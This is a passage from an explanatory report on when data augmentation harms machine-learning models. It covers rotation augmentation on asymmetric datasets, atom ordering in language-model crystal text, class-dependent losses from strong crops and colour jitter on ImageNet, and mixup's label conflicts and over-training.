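R = (1 − 1/γ₀) + σ² / (γ₀ − 1),  where γ₀ = d₀/n > 1

Replacing d₀ with d in the same formula gives the risk without augmentation. Suppose σ² = 1 and there are 4 times as many features as training examples, but only 1.1 times as many invariant features. The risk is about 1.1 without augmentation and about 10.1 with it. Augmentation raises the risk because it leaves barely more usable features than examples. There is then almost no freedom in how to fit the data, so fitting the noise exactly requires extreme coefficients. This doesn't contradict the variance result for exact symmetry, which applies to the average of separate estimates rather than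 to a single model trained on all the copies.

Augmentation can also hurt when the data are asymmetric, for example when objects have a usual orientation. In such data, a feature that changes under rotation can still help predict the label, because it correlates with an invariant feature that determines the label. Augmentation makes the non-invariant feature unusable. To study this, Lawrence and colleagues set up d_c pairs, each with one invariant and one non-invariant feature, and let the correlation within each pair become nearly perfect. They used more invariant features than examples to avoid the spike in risk described above. Here γ_c denotes d_c/n.

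| Number of pairs | Result as the correlation becomes nearly perfect |
|---|---|
| Fewer pairs than examples (γ_c < 1) | Neither method is biased, and augmentation has the larger variance |
| More pairs than examples (γ_c > 1) | Both methods have the same bias, and augmentation has the larger variance if γ₀ − γ_c/2 < ½ |

In simulations with 200 repetitions, augmentation also raised the risk when the correlations were strong. The result is for a simplified linear model. It shows one way augmentation can do harm, but not how often this happens in real datasets.

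### Testing real datasets for asymmetry

To find out how asymmetric real datasets are, Lawrence and colleagues train a small classifier to distinguish original examples from transformed ones:

1. Split the unlabelled data randomly into two halves.
2. Apply a random transformation to every example in one half.
3. Train the classifier to tell which half an example comes from.
4. Measure its accuracy on examples kept out of training, prepared in the same way.

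If transformed examples are as likely as originals, no classifier can tell them apart with better than 50% accuracy. Higher accuracy means the data have preferred orientations.

The highest possible score depends on the number of transformations. Suppose every image is upright and the random transformation is a turn of 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. A quarter of the transformed images stay upright, and nothing distinguishes them from originals. The best rule is to call every upright image an original. It is right about all the originals and three quarters of the transformed images, which gives

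½ × 1 + ½ × ¾ = 87.5%

For a group of |G| transformations and data in a single orientation, the ceiling is 1 − 1/(2|G|). With two equally common orientations out of the four, it would be 75%. Rotations in three dimensions form an infinite set, so their ceiling is 100%.

The researchers applied the test to several datasets and also trained models on them with and without random rotations. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and ModelNet40 contains computer models of objects in 40 categories, such as chairs. QM7b and QM9 contain small molecules whose properties the models predict. In the results below, the test examples kept their original orientation. The molecular results are mean absolute errors, so lower is better.

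| Dataset and task | Score on the asymmetry test | Without augmentation | With augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, accuracy | 86.9% | 98.8% | 97.6% |
| ModelNet40, accuracy | 93.9% | 78.1% | 62.0% |
| QM7b, dipole moment (10⁻³ atomic units) | 89.7% | 100 | 52 |
| QM7b, polarisability (10⁻¹ a₀³) | 89.7% | 7.2 | 5.5 |
| QM9, size of dipole moment (10⁻³ debye) | 98.3% | 275 | 245 |

All four datasets are strongly asymmetric, but augmentation did harm on only two of them, MNIST and ModelNet40. On MNIST, it doubled the error rate from 1.2% to 2.4%, but this is the less convincing case of harm with correct labels because the correct label for a rotated 6 is disputed. ModelNet40 is clearer, because rotating a chair doesn't change its label.

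Most of the drop on ModelNet40 seems to come from no longer using orientation. A network that is rotation-invariant by design, and so needs no rotated copies, scored 60.1%, close to the 62.0% of the augmented model, which had also stopped using orientation.

That information is useful only when objects appear in their usual position. On randomly rotated test objects, the ModelNet40 model trained without augmentation scored 16.9%, and the augmented one scored 62.4%. On rotated digits, the scores were 40.7% and 97.6%. On ModelNet40, rotation augmentation lowered in-distribution accuracy by 16 points but raised accuracy on rotated objects by more than 45. A developer who expects rotated objects would accept that loss.

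### Why augmentation helped with molecules

The asymmetry test ignores labels, so it can't reveal whether orientation is useful for the task. Lawrence and colleagues therefore add a task-dependent measure. They extract the orientation of each example with an untrained network whose output turns along with its input, and train a second model to predict the label from this orientation alone. They then repeat the procedure on randomly rotated examples, whose orientation contains no information about the label. The measure is the ratio of the two losses:

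t = L(rotated) / L(original)

A value near 1 means that orientation carries almost no information about the label, and a larger value means that augmentation would destroy useful information. For classification, the measure is the accuracy on original examples divided by the accuracy on rotated ones, so higher values mean the same thing.

| Task | t |
|---|---|
| QM7b molecules, deliberately aligned by their dipole moment | 3.54 |
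| ModelNet40 | 1.41 |
| QM7b dipole moment, original orientation | 1.03 |
| Three properties in QM9 | 1.02 to 1.05 |

To check the method, the researchers turned each molecule so that its dipole moment pointed along a fixed axis, which makes the direction trivial to predict for a model that can use orientation. As expected, an ordinary model trained without augmentation beat one with built-in rotation symmetry. In ModelNet40, orientation alone identified the category 12.5% of the time, compared with 8.9% after random rotation.

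The preferred orientations in QM9 probably come from the software that generated the coordinates, which can align molecules by default. This alignment makes the original molecules easy to tell from augmented copies but has little to do with the properties being predicted. The measure separates the datasets where augmentation hurt from those where it helped, but the evidence comes from only a few tasks, and the researchers haven't established a threshold above which augmentation is unwise.

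A low value of t explains why rotation did not harm the molecular models, but not why it improved them. Lawrence and colleagues suggest that rotation helped because the same small group of atoms can occur at many angles in different molecules, even if the whole molecules are aligned. A network that builds its prediction from such groups benefits from recognising them at any angle. When the researchers cut QM9 molecules into small neighbourhoods, the score on the asymmetry test fell from 98.3% to 65.9%.

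ModelNet40 showed the same pattern, with a score of 55.6% for sets of 10 neighbouring points and 96.6% for whole objects of 1,024 points. Rotation still lowered accuracy on ModelNet40, so local symmetry can't be the whole explanation. A plausible explanation is that recognising local parts at any angle helps in both cases, but losing the overall orientation outweighs this benefit when orientation helps to identify the object. The researchers say a causal link is hard to establish.

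### The order of atoms in text

The same problem can occur with a convention in a language model's training text. In *Fine-Tuned Language Models Generate Stable Inorganic Materials as Text*, Gruver, Sriram and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's LLaMA-2 language models to write descriptions of crystals. A crystal is a small cell of atoms repeated in every direction. Each description gives the cell's lengths and angles, then lists each atom's element and coordinates.

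The order of the atoms has no physical meaning, so a shuffled list describes the same crystal. Shuffling therefore looks like a perfectly safe augmentation. In early experiments with the model of 7 billion parameters, it lowered both measures of validity:

| Training text | Structurally valid | Compositionally valid |
|---|---|---|
| Original atom order | 92.5% | 82.9% |
| Shuffled atom order | 89.2% | 81.7% |

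A structure is valid if its atoms don't overlap too closely, and a composition is valid if its electric charges balance. The differences are modest, and Gruver and colleagues give no estimate of random variation, so the smaller one in particular may be due to chance. They kept the atoms in their original order because it often contained useful information, for instance by grouping certain elements together. They did use another physically meaningless change, shifting all the atoms by the same random amount within the repeating cell.

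Lawrence and colleagues suspected that the descriptions followed a convention for ordering atoms. They ran their asymmetry test with DistilBERT, a small language model, which distinguished original from shuffled descriptions with 95% accuracy.

The convention matters partly because language models produce text one piece at a time, so a regular order makes the next atom easier to predict. A list of four different atoms has 24 possible orders, and training on shuffled text spreads the model's probability over all of them, although a single order would describe the crystal. A model that generates descriptions has to choose an order every time, whereas a classifier could learn to ignore the order and still give the right answer.

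### Simple models and large transformations

Augmentation can also hurt when a model is too simple to fit both the originals and the copies. Shao and colleagues analyse this using probably approximately correct (PAC) learning theory, which concerns how many examples a method needs to reach error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. If some available function labels all originals and copies correctly, augmentation helps, although better methods exist. If no function does, but one labels all the real data correctly, augmentation can require far more examples than training without it.

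Their illustration is a set of 2*d* images in which all land birds appear on land and all water birds on water. The model can choose between only two rules. One calls every bird on water a water bird, and the other calls it a land bird. Without augmentation, a single labelled image is enough to find the correct rule. Augmentation adds a copy of each image with the background exchanged and the label unchanged. Both rules are then wrong on exactly half of the augmented set, so the training loss is the same for both. With augmentation, the number of examples needed for a reliable result grows in proportion to *d*.

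A large neural network could avoid the problem by learning the shape of the birds. The background rule would also fail if water birds later appeared on land, and exchanging backgrounds might well improve accuracy then. Another result of the analysis is more relevant to practice. When no available function fits both the originals and the copies, the best methods must use information about which examples are originals, and standard augmentation discards it.

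Bouyahia and colleagues add a measure called the group diameter, the greatest distance that any transformation in the set can move an input. It limits all three parts of their bound on the gap between training loss and real risk. When the diameter is small, augmentation does little to stop the model from memorising individual training examples. Increasing it makes the model depend less on those examples but moves the augmented data further from the real data. The theory thus favours moderate augmentation. In experiments on MNIST and on small pictures of clothing, with slight rotations and shifts, the bound followed the measured gap.

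However, the size of a transformation alone doesn't predict harm. Training on arbitrary 3D rotations improved predictions for the molecules in QM9 but lowered accuracy on the aligned objects in ModelNet40 by 16 points.

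## Why do strong crops and colour changes hurt some image classes?

Strong crops hurt some classes mainly because a crop from one class can look like a typical picture of another. A close crop of a car may show only a wheel, and a model trained on that crop with the label "car" may later classify pictures of wheels as cars. Colour changes cause similar confusions between classes that differ mainly in colour or texture. The losses are real but smaller than researchers first reported, because many apparent errors are labels that are also correct for the image.

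### How a random resized crop works

Most image classifiers train with random resized crops. For a photograph of height H and width W, the program does the following:

1. It draws a scale s, the share of the area to keep, at random between 0.08 and 1.
2. It draws an aspect ratio r, the crop's width divided by its height, between 3/4 and 4/3.
3. It cuts out a rectangle √(sHWr) pixels wide and √(sHW/r) pixels high at a random position.
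4. It resizes the rectangle to a fixed square, usually 224 by 224 pixels.

The lower limit on s sets the augmentation strength: 8% is strong and 60% is mild. At s = 0.08, a square crop spans 28% of a square photograph's width and height, because √0.08 ≈ 0.28. Resizing then makes everything in the crop 12.5 times larger in area than if the whole photograph were resized to the same dimensions. In a side view of a car, a crop of that size can contain little more than one wheel.

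The average crop keeps 54% of a photograph's area, and only about 18% of crops keep less than a quarter. But over 88 epochs, training uses about 16 of these small crops from each photograph.

In *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021) tested which part of random resized cropping improves accuracy. ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, scored 63.5% on ImageNet without augmentation and 70.1% with random resized crops. Varying only the size of a central crop gave 67.8%, while shifting the picture by up to 30% with a fixed crop size gave 69.1%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from moving the object around the frame.

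The smallest crops help little and can reduce accuracy if they are too common. When Bouchacourt and colleagues changed the distribution of crop sizes so that the average crop kept only 16% of the image's area, accuracy fell to 63.7%, about the same as with no augmentation. Accuracy was 70.2% when the average crop kept 69% of the area.

### Losses hidden in the average

Although random resized crops raised average accuracy by more than six points, they lowered it for 12.3% of classes. Bouchacourt and colleagues trained five models with the crops and five without, and compared every pair. Some classes lost accuracy in nearly all 25 comparisons:

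| Class | Comparisons in which cropping hurt | Average loss when it did (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Cassette player | 100% | 22.0 |
| Maillot (a swimsuit) | 100% | 21.2 |
| Palace | 100% | 4.4 |
| Academic gown | 92% | 13.6 |
| Missile | 88% | 11.8 |
| Mashed potato | 88% | 9.1 |
| Barn spider | 80% | 7.7 |

They found no pattern in the names of these classes, which were not noticeably closer to one another in meaning than to other classes.

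In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) lowered the limit on s in steps from 100% to 8%, and averaged the results of 20 models of the larger ResNet-50 at each setting. Average accuracy rose as the crops became stronger, but accuracy fell from 68% to 46% on barn spiders and from 62% to 40% on academic gowns. They found statistical evidence that cropping failed to improve 4.5% of classes at the 95% confidence level, and 2.6% at the 99% level.

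They also calculated that average accuracy would rise from 77.1% to 79.4% if each class were scored at its own best crop setting. The higher figure is probably too optimistic. ImageNet's validation set has only 50 pictures per class, so a single picture changes a class's accuracy by two percentage points, and picking the best of many settings for each class partly picks lucky results.

The losses can carry over to other tasks. Balestriero and colleagues froze their ImageNet networks and trained a simple classifier on top of them to recognise 10,000 species from iNaturalist. For one species, accuracy was 70% when the ImageNet network had been trained without random crops and 30% when it had been trained with them. A developer who downloads the network with the best average score could therefore choose the worst one for the species they care about.

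Their first explanation was that some classes become unrecognisable with less cropping than others. They gave cropped pictures to six trained networks, which on average recognised the objects until less than about 30% of the picture remained. For some classes 8% was enough, while for others accuracy began to fall at around 50%. Cropping can therefore unbalance a dataset with equal numbers of pictures per class, because some classes are left with far fewer pictures that still show what the label names.

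This can't be the whole explanation, because weight decay and dropout also hurt some classes while improving the average, and neither changes the images or their labels. Weight decay keeps a network's parameters small, and dropout switches off random parts of the network during training.

### How many of the errors are errors?

Standard ImageNet scoring counts only one label per picture as correct, even when the picture shows several objects or fits two class names. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the crop experiment and scored the models a second time with reassessed labels. Human annotators had checked labels that large vision models proposed and could accept more than one per picture. Under this scoring, a prediction is correct if it matches any accepted label.

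Most of the loss disappeared under the reassessed labels. On the 50 classes that strong crops hurt most under the original labels, accuracy fell by 5 points under those labels but by only 1 point under the reassessed ones. The number of classes that lost more than 4 points fell from 83 to 37, and no class lost more than 11. The barn spider had become the standard example of the problem because its accuracy under the original labels fell from 63% to 47% as the limit on s went from 70% to 8%. Under the reassessed labels, the strongest crops gave the class its highest accuracy.

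The remaining harm is somewhat larger than the 1-point figure. Kirichenko and colleagues chose those 50 classes by their accuracy losses under the original labels, so the group contains many classes whose losses came from the labelling. Some of the classes that lose most under the new labels are not among the 50.

The researchers examined what models confused with the worst-affected classes under either set of labels, leaving out animals because their ImageNet labels are especially unreliable. They sorted the confusions that strong crops had made more common into four kinds, based on how similar the class names were in meaning and how often both labels fitted the same picture. In the table, "label overlap" is the share of one class's pictures that also have the other label, and the last column is the increase in how often models mistook the first class for the second.

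| Kind of confusion | Share | Example | Label overlap | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained | 53% | Frying pan → wok | 9% | 3.4 |
| Co-occurring | 21% | Academic gown → mortarboard | 72% | 18.4 |
| Ambiguous | 16% | Sunglass → sunglasses | 87% | 13.0 |
| Unrelated | 10% | Bath towel → pillow | 0% | 4.4 |

These shares describe all confusions on the affected classes, including predictions that are correct under the reassessed labels. They are approximate because those labels still contain mistakes and the measures of similarity in meaning are crude.

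The ambiguous confusions are hardly mistakes. "Sunglass" and "sunglasses" are separate ImageNet classes for usually the same object, and a model can tell them apart only by accidental differences in how people collected the pictures. Changing the crop strength makes the model predict one label more often and the other less often, which raises accuracy on one class and lowers it on the other.

Co-occurring classes are different objects that often appear in the same picture. Graduates wear gowns and mortarboards together, so a crop from a photograph labelled "mortarboard" may show only the gown. A model trained on such crops can learn to label a gown "mortarboard". The reverse also happens when a crop labelled "academic gown" shows only the hat. If an image contains both objects, either label can be counted as correct, but labelling a hat on its own "academic gown" is still an error.

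With fine-grained and unrelated classes, a whole picture seldom fits both labels, but cropping makes images from the two classes look more alike. A close view of the curved metal side of a frying pan could be part of a wok, and a patch of white cloth could be part of a towel or a pillow. If such crops come from both classes, the model trains on nearly identical inputs with different labels. Confusions between unrelated classes are the rarest but probably the most serious, because the wrong label, such as "pillow" for a towel, is not an acceptable alternative name for the object.

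A shortage of training pictures may partly explain why strong crops hurt some classes. Of the 104 ImageNet classes with fewer training pictures than the rest, 21% were among those that strong crops hurt most. But the 104 classes lost only 0.6 points on average, so scarcity explains at most a small part of the effect.

### Which class needs weaker augmentation?

Balestriero and colleagues tried to protect the classes that random crops harm by applying the crops only to the classes that gained from them. The uncropped classes still lost accuracy as the crops on the others became stronger. The researchers suggested that augmentation changes the model as a whole, and that exempting 1% to 5% of classes is too little to undo this.

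Kirichenko and colleagues explain the harm more specifically. If accuracy on pictures of wheels falls because the model labels them as cars, the cause is the crops of car pictures, some of which show little more than a wheel. Leaving the wheel pictures uncropped doesn't remove those misleading crops. It probably lowers accuracy on wheels further, because close-up views of wheels then appear in training mostly under the label "car".

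They therefore weakened the crops for the classes that absorb the errors. For each class l and crop limit s, they counted two kinds of mistake:

- false positives, FP(s), pictures of other classes that the model calls l
- false negatives, FN(s), pictures of l that the model calls something else

They picked the classes whose false positives had grown most under strong crops, and gave each one the limit that minimised its total number of mistakes:

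s* = argmin [ FP(s) + FN(s) ]

Counting both kinds of error matters because removing all augmentation from "car" would stop the misleading crops but make cars harder to recognise. All other classes kept the strong 8% crop limit.

| Random crops in training | All classes | 50 harmed classes | Other 950 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong for every class (8%) | 76.8% | 53.9% | 78.0% |
| Mild for every class (60%) | 74.7% | 59.1% | 75.5% |
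| None for the harmed classes | 76.1% | 43.0% | 77.9% |
| Weaker for 10 absorbing classes | 76.7% | 55.0% | 77.8% |
| Weaker for 50 absorbing classes | 76.7% | 56.3% | 77.8% |

Exempting the harmed classes lowered their accuracy by another 11 points. Adjusting the 50 absorbing classes instead recovered 2.4 points, a little under half of what mild crops for all classes would have recovered, and lowered average accuracy by only 0.1 points. The difference between the two results is good evidence that the harm comes from interactions between classes.

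The size of the gain is less certain, because the researchers chose the classes and crop limits from mistakes on the validation pictures and then measured the improvement on the same pictures. The method also takes a lot of compute, since it requires training models at many crop strengths before the final one. A version that needed less compute did not work. When the researchers took a model trained with strong crops and trained it for five more epochs with the adjusted limits, accuracy on the harmed classes fell to 53.4%. They suspect that the model had already memorised the training pictures.

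Other attempts to adapt augmentation to each class have had mixed results. Bouchacourt and colleagues looked for transformations that make two pictures of the same class more alike, which would suggest that the class naturally varies in that way. They found at least one for every class, but none that worked for all classes. Rotation suited velvet, wool and handkerchiefs, for example, since cloth has no usual way up. Yet training with class-specific augmentation gave no significant improvement on ImageNet. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) uses a method based on a two-player game and reports that, on five datasets, it limits how much augmentation widens the spread of accuracies across classes.

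### Objects look larger in training than in testing

Cropping also changes the apparent size of objects, which can lower accuracy in every class. To test a classifier, developers usually resize the photograph so that its shorter side is 256 pixels, then cut out the central 224 by 224 square. For a square photograph, this square covers about 77% of the area, according to *Resolution Switchable Networks for Runtime Efficient Image Recognition* (2020), compared with an average of 54% for a training crop. Both crops end up at 224 by 224 pixels, so the same object usually looks larger in training.

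Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019), in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, worked out the difference. For a square photograph and a square crop,

size in testing / size in training = √s × 256/224

The average of √s is about 0.71, so objects look about 0.80 times as wide in testing as in training. Compared with the smallest training crops, they look about a third as wide. Convolutional networks have to learn from examples that small and large horses are the same kind of animal, so this mismatch lowers accuracy.

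One repair is to enlarge the test pictures. Touvron and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 at 224 pixels and changed only the size of the test images:

| Test image (pixels per side) | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| 128 | 65.4% |
| 224 | 77.0% |
| 256 | 78.0% |
| 288 | 78.4% |
| 320 | 78.3% |
| 384 | 77.7% |
| 448 | 76.6% |

The best size was 288 pixels, close to the 280 that would cancel a ratio of 0.80. Accuracy falls again at larger sizes partly because the network averages its internal signals over a grid, which has 7 by 7 cells for a 224-pixel image and 14 by 14 for a 448-pixel one. Averages over more cells vary less, so the final layers receive values unlike those in training. Briefly retraining the last layers on larger images, prepared in the same way as the test images, raised accuracy to 79.0% at 384 pixels. With the same retraining, a network trained on 128-pixel images reached 77.1%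 on 224-pixel ones, slightly better than a network trained at 224 pixels in the usual way.

This mismatch probably does not cause the losses in particular classes. Kirichenko and colleagues trained at 176 pixels and tested at 224. This enlargement by a factor of 1.27 roughly cancels the factor of 0.80 for strong crops, but their worst-affected classes still lost accuracy.

### Texture and background

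A small crop often cuts through an object's outline but leaves its surface visible. A crop of an elephant may lose the trunk and legs but still be full of grey, wrinkled skin. Training on such crops makes shape a less reliable clue than texture.

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) trained four networks on ImageNet with random crops and with fixed central crops. To measure the effect, they used 1,200 artificial images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a knife with elephant skin. Shape bias is the percentage of answers that name the shape, out of all answers that correctly name either the shape or the texture.

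| Network | Shape bias, random crops | Shape bias, central crops | ImageNet accuracy, random crops | ImageNet accuracy, central crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 28.2% | 37.5% | 56.4% | 50.7% |
| VGG16 | 11.2% | 15.8% | 71.8% | 62.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.5% | 28.4% | 76.6% | 70.7% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 23.1% | 27.9% | 80.3% | 77.3% |

Random crops increased reliance on texture in all four networks, and also increased accuracy. Even with central crops, every network classified images by texture more often than by shape, so random cropping strengthens a preference that ImageNet training already produces. Raising the minimum crop size in steps from 8% to 64% increased reliance on shape and lowered ImageNet accuracy.

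Whether relying on texture does harm depends on the test data, since texture is a useful clue in ordinary photographs but largely missing from drawings. Hermann and colleagues also tested ResNet-50 on sketches of the ImageNet classes. Adding colour distortion, blur and noise to the usual random crops raised accuracy on sketches from 22.4% to 29.8% and lowered it on ImageNet from 76.6% to 75.9%. With those changes in place, raising the minimum crop size to 64% added only 1.1 points on sketches and lowered ImageNet accuracy by 2.4 points. Small crops therefore seem to do limited damage on sketches, and varying the appearance of the pictures offsets it with less loss of accuracy on ImageNet.

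A higher shape bias may not help much elsewhere. *BiasBed* (2022) used formal significance tests to evaluate several methods for reducing texture bias. On the datasets that were truly out of distribution, none of the methods significantly outperformed plain training on ImageNet.

Crops can also remove the object and leave the background. *ModelDiff* (2022) compared models trained with and without standard augmentation on LIVING17, a dataset of animal photographs, by tracing which training pictures influenced each prediction. Training pictures with web-like patterns strongly influenced predictions on test pictures that contained spider webs, but only in models trained with augmentation. The same was true of training pictures with a yellow and black texture and test pictures of salamanders with yellow spots. A web is a helpful clue when it appears with a spider, but it could mislead the model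 when it is empty or contains something else.

### Colour changes

Random crops make a model rely more on texture, and colour changes reduce that reliance. In Hermann and colleagues' experiments, adding colour distortion to random crops raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 25.8% and its ImageNet accuracy from 76.6% to 76.9%. Colour changes hurt classes that are recognised partly by their colour. A hue setting of 0.1 can shift hue by up to a tenth of the colour wheel, which is enough to make an orange as yellow as a lemon.

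Kirichenko and colleagues added small random colour changes, called colour jitter, to the strongest crops. When they applied jitter to half the training images at a strength of 0.1, average accuracy rose by about 0.1 points and most classes improved, but a substantial number got worse. More frequent or stronger jitter also lowered average accuracy. RandAugment, which includes colour changes, raised average accuracy by about 0.5 points but lowered accuracy by about 4 points in a minority of classes.

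For both methods, the confusions that increased were often between classes that a viewer tells apart by colour or texture. As with cropping, altered pictures of one class resemble ordinary pictures of another. The safe amount of change also differs between classes. When Balestriero and colleagues tested their six trained networks on colour-jittered pictures, some classes became unrecognisable at much lower levels of jitter than others, and these were mostly the same classes across the networks. The same pattern occurs with mixup, which *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) examines.

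### Vision transformers and smaller datasets

Most of these experiments used convolutional networks. Vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and learn how the patches relate, show the same class-level losses, though perhaps in fewer classes. In the statistical test by Balestriero and colleagues, cropping failed to improve 1.0% of classes for a small vision transformer, compared with 4.5% for ResNet-50. The figure was 0.1% for ConvNeXt-Tiny, a more modern convolutional network, so the difference isn't simply between convolutional networks and transformers. The test also doesn't count classes that improve much less than others.

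Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a small vision transformer and found that strong crops hurt a similar set of classes and caused the same four kinds of confusion. Their remedy, weakening the crops for just 10 absorbing classes, again raised accuracy on the harmed classes, from 52.3% to 55.5%. This suggests that the overlap comes from the cropped pictures themselves and affects any network that trains on them.

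Angelakis and Rass (2024), in *A data-centric approach to class-specific bias in image data augmentation*, looked for the effect in smaller datasets. They cropped every training image at a random position, removing a set percentage of its width and height, then enlarged the rest to full size and tested on whole images. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-50's average accuracy peaked at 76.4% with 10% of the width and height removed, and fell to about 21% with 70% removed.

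Classes behaved very differently on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing. Accuracy on sandals peaked at 99.4% when the crops removed 36% of each side. Accuracy on coats began to fall from 86% when the crops removed 10%, and was close to zero at 43%. Part of a sandal still looks like a sandal, whereas the middle of a coat could belong to a shirt or a dress. However, some of the drop for coats may be due to the size mismatch, because at high settings the networks trained only on enlarged details but were tested on whole garments.

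A Swin transformer, a type of vision transformer, withstood stronger crops than ResNet-50 on the same dataset. Its accuracy began to fall steeply at a removal of 30% for coats and 47% for dresses, compared with 23% and 40% for ResNet-50. Trousers and sandals stayed accurate even under very strong crops. The transformer's best average accuracy was slightly below ResNet-50's. Angelakis and Rass suggest that developers who use strong augmentation without checking each class might accept that small loss for the wider safety margin, but they tested the transformer only on this dataset.

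## What goes wrong when images are blended, pasted or generated?

Blended, pasted and generated images can lower accuracy for different reasons. A blend can look like a real image of another class, a pasted object can sit where such objects never appear, and generated images can differ from real ones in ways that affect the classifier. All three methods also improve accuracy in many experiments, and the same set of generated images can help a weak classifier but harm a strong one.

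### Blends that land on another class

Mixup blends two examples, x and x′, and their labels in the proportions λ and 1 − λ, where λ is drawn from a Beta(α, α) distribution. With α = 1, all values of λ between 0 and 1 are equally likely, and with a smaller α most blends are close to one of the originals.

Blending two examples can create a new one whose label conflicts with the existing data, even in a dataset of three numbers. Suppose two examples of class A are at −1 and +1, and one example of class B is at 0. Averaging the two A examples gives a new example at 0 with the label A, but the example already at 0 has the label B.

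Blending two images can produce a valid input with the wrong label, a problem that Guo, Mao and Zhang (2018) named manifold intrusion in *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization*. They call the set of all valid inputs the data manifold and assume that each valid input has exactly one correct label. A blend of two classes has a mixed label, so that label must be wrong if the blend falls on the manifold. In their MNIST example, the average of a 1 and a 5 looks like a handwritten 8 but is labelled "half 1, half 5". A classifier cannot give both that label and "8" for the same picture, so training ends in a compromise that fits the real digits less well.

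In *GenLabel*, Sohn, Shang and colleagues (2022) calculated the harm from blending the three numbers, using a simple classifier with one parameter. The best boundaries lie halfway between the classes, which gives a margin (the distance from a boundary to the nearest training example) of 1/2. Training on all blends reduced the margin to 7/16, and blending only examples of different classes restored it to 1/2. The handwritten 8 came from blending two different classes, so that rule wouldn't have prevented it.

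Guo and colleagues compared error rates on eight image datasets, using the default α. Their method, AdaMixUp, is designed to avoid intrusion by steering training away from blends that look real. One network sets a range of λ for each pair of images, and another learns to distinguish blends from real images.

| Dataset | Error without mixup (%) | Mixup (%) | AdaMixUp (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
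| Fashion-MNIST | 7.37 | 6.92 | 6.21 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 4.50 | 3.80 | 3.12 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.53 | 4.24 | 3.52 |
| CIFAR-10, a fifth of the images | 7.68 | 7.88 | 6.85 |
| CIFAR-100 | 25.6 | 21.14 | 20.97 |
| CIFAR-100, a fifth of the images | 28.47 | 29.39 | 26.72 |
| ImageNet, small crops | 53.00 | 54.89 | 49.17 |

Mixup raised the error on four of the eight datasets, though the difference on MNIST was only five test images. The table doesn't show that intrusion was the cause. Removing the network that recognises blends gave better evidence, because AdaMixUp's error on CIFAR-100 then rose from 20.97% to 24.75%. Yet on MNIST, AdaMixUp chose weights that averaged almost exactly one half, the same proportion at which the 1 and the 5 made an 8. Some of its advantage may therefore come from something other than avoiding intrusion.

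Sohn and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by removing the intruding blends and changing nothing else. A blend counted as intruding if its nearest real training example belonged to neither of the blended classes. They used 38 tabular datasets with at most 20 features per example. Removing the intruding blends raised accuracy by more than 1% on 24 datasets and made a difference of at most 1% on the other 14. With so few features, a blend is much more likely to land near a real example than it would be among photographs with thousands of pixels, so intrusion probably matters less for photographs than these results suggest.

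Discarding the intruding blends isn't the only remedy. GenLabel keeps them and corrects their labels. It first estimates how likely each class c is to produce a given input, p_c(x), and then gives the blend x̃ the label

share of class c = p_c(x̃) / Σₖ pₖ(x̃)

In the example of the three numbers, this would label the blend at 0 as B. Relabelling can also help where no blend intrudes, because the correct label rarely changes in a straight line between two examples. The correct label for a blend that is 70% cat by weight may be close to 100% cat. When Sohn and colleagues removed intruding blends from 160 datasets and replaced the straight-line labels with an S-shaped curve, accuracy rose on 87 datasets, stayed the same on 23 and fell on 50.

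### Training too long with mixup

Mixup can help early in training and do harm later. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for up to 1,600 epochs without any other augmentation. After about 200 epochs, the mixup model's test accuracy began to fall, although its training loss was still improving. The model trained without mixup showed no such decline. The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-100 with a larger network, and the decline began sooner on smaller datasets.

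Their explanation is that mixup adds errors to the labels, and that a model fits the true pattern before it fits the errors. Suppose the correct output for an input x is x². An even blend of the inputs 0 and 2 is the input 1, and its blended label is (0 + 4)/2 = 2, but the correct output is 1. For this function, the error in the label is

λ(1 − λ)(x − x′)²

so it is largest for even blends of distant examples.

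Liu and colleagues then analysed how such errors affect a simple regression model during training. In the simplest case, their upper limit on the excess risk after training time t has the form

S·e^(−2kt) + N·(1 − e^(−kt))²

plus a constant. S is the size of the true pattern, N the size of the label errors, and k the speed of learning. The first term shrinks as the model learns the pattern, and the second grows as it fits the errors. With S = 1 and N = 0.25, the sum falls from 1 to 0.2 and then climbs back to 0.25. Liu and colleagues accept that a regression model may not fully explain what happens in classification. In a small simulated regression, though, the decline came earlier when they fixed λ at one half, as the theory predicts.

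The over-trained models also ended in sharper loss minima, whereas augmentation more often leads to flatter ones. Switching from mixup to ordinary training at the right time prevented the decline. Switching too early lost some of mixup's benefit, and switching too late left the model with errors it had already memorised. The gains that He et al. found from finishing training on ordinary images are consistent with this account.

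In runs of up to 7,000 epochs, adding crops and flips greatly delayed the point at which further training with mixup began to harm generalisation, even with only a tenth of CIFAR-10. Most image classifiers train with crops and flips for a few hundred epochs at most, so over-training with mixup is mainly a risk in unusually long runs on small datasets.

### Blended sentences

Nobody can average two words, so mixup for text usually blends embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model represents sentences:

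h̃ = λh + (1 − λ)h′

People can't read a blended embedding, which makes label conflicts hard to detect. In *inversedMixup*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turned the blends into sentences. They trained a small network, called an adaptor, to convert the embeddings of a BERT classifier into input for the language model LLaMA-3-8B, which wrote the corresponding sentence. The adaptor learned this by reconstructing ordinary sentences, first those in a large collection of unlabelled text and then those in the classifier's training data.

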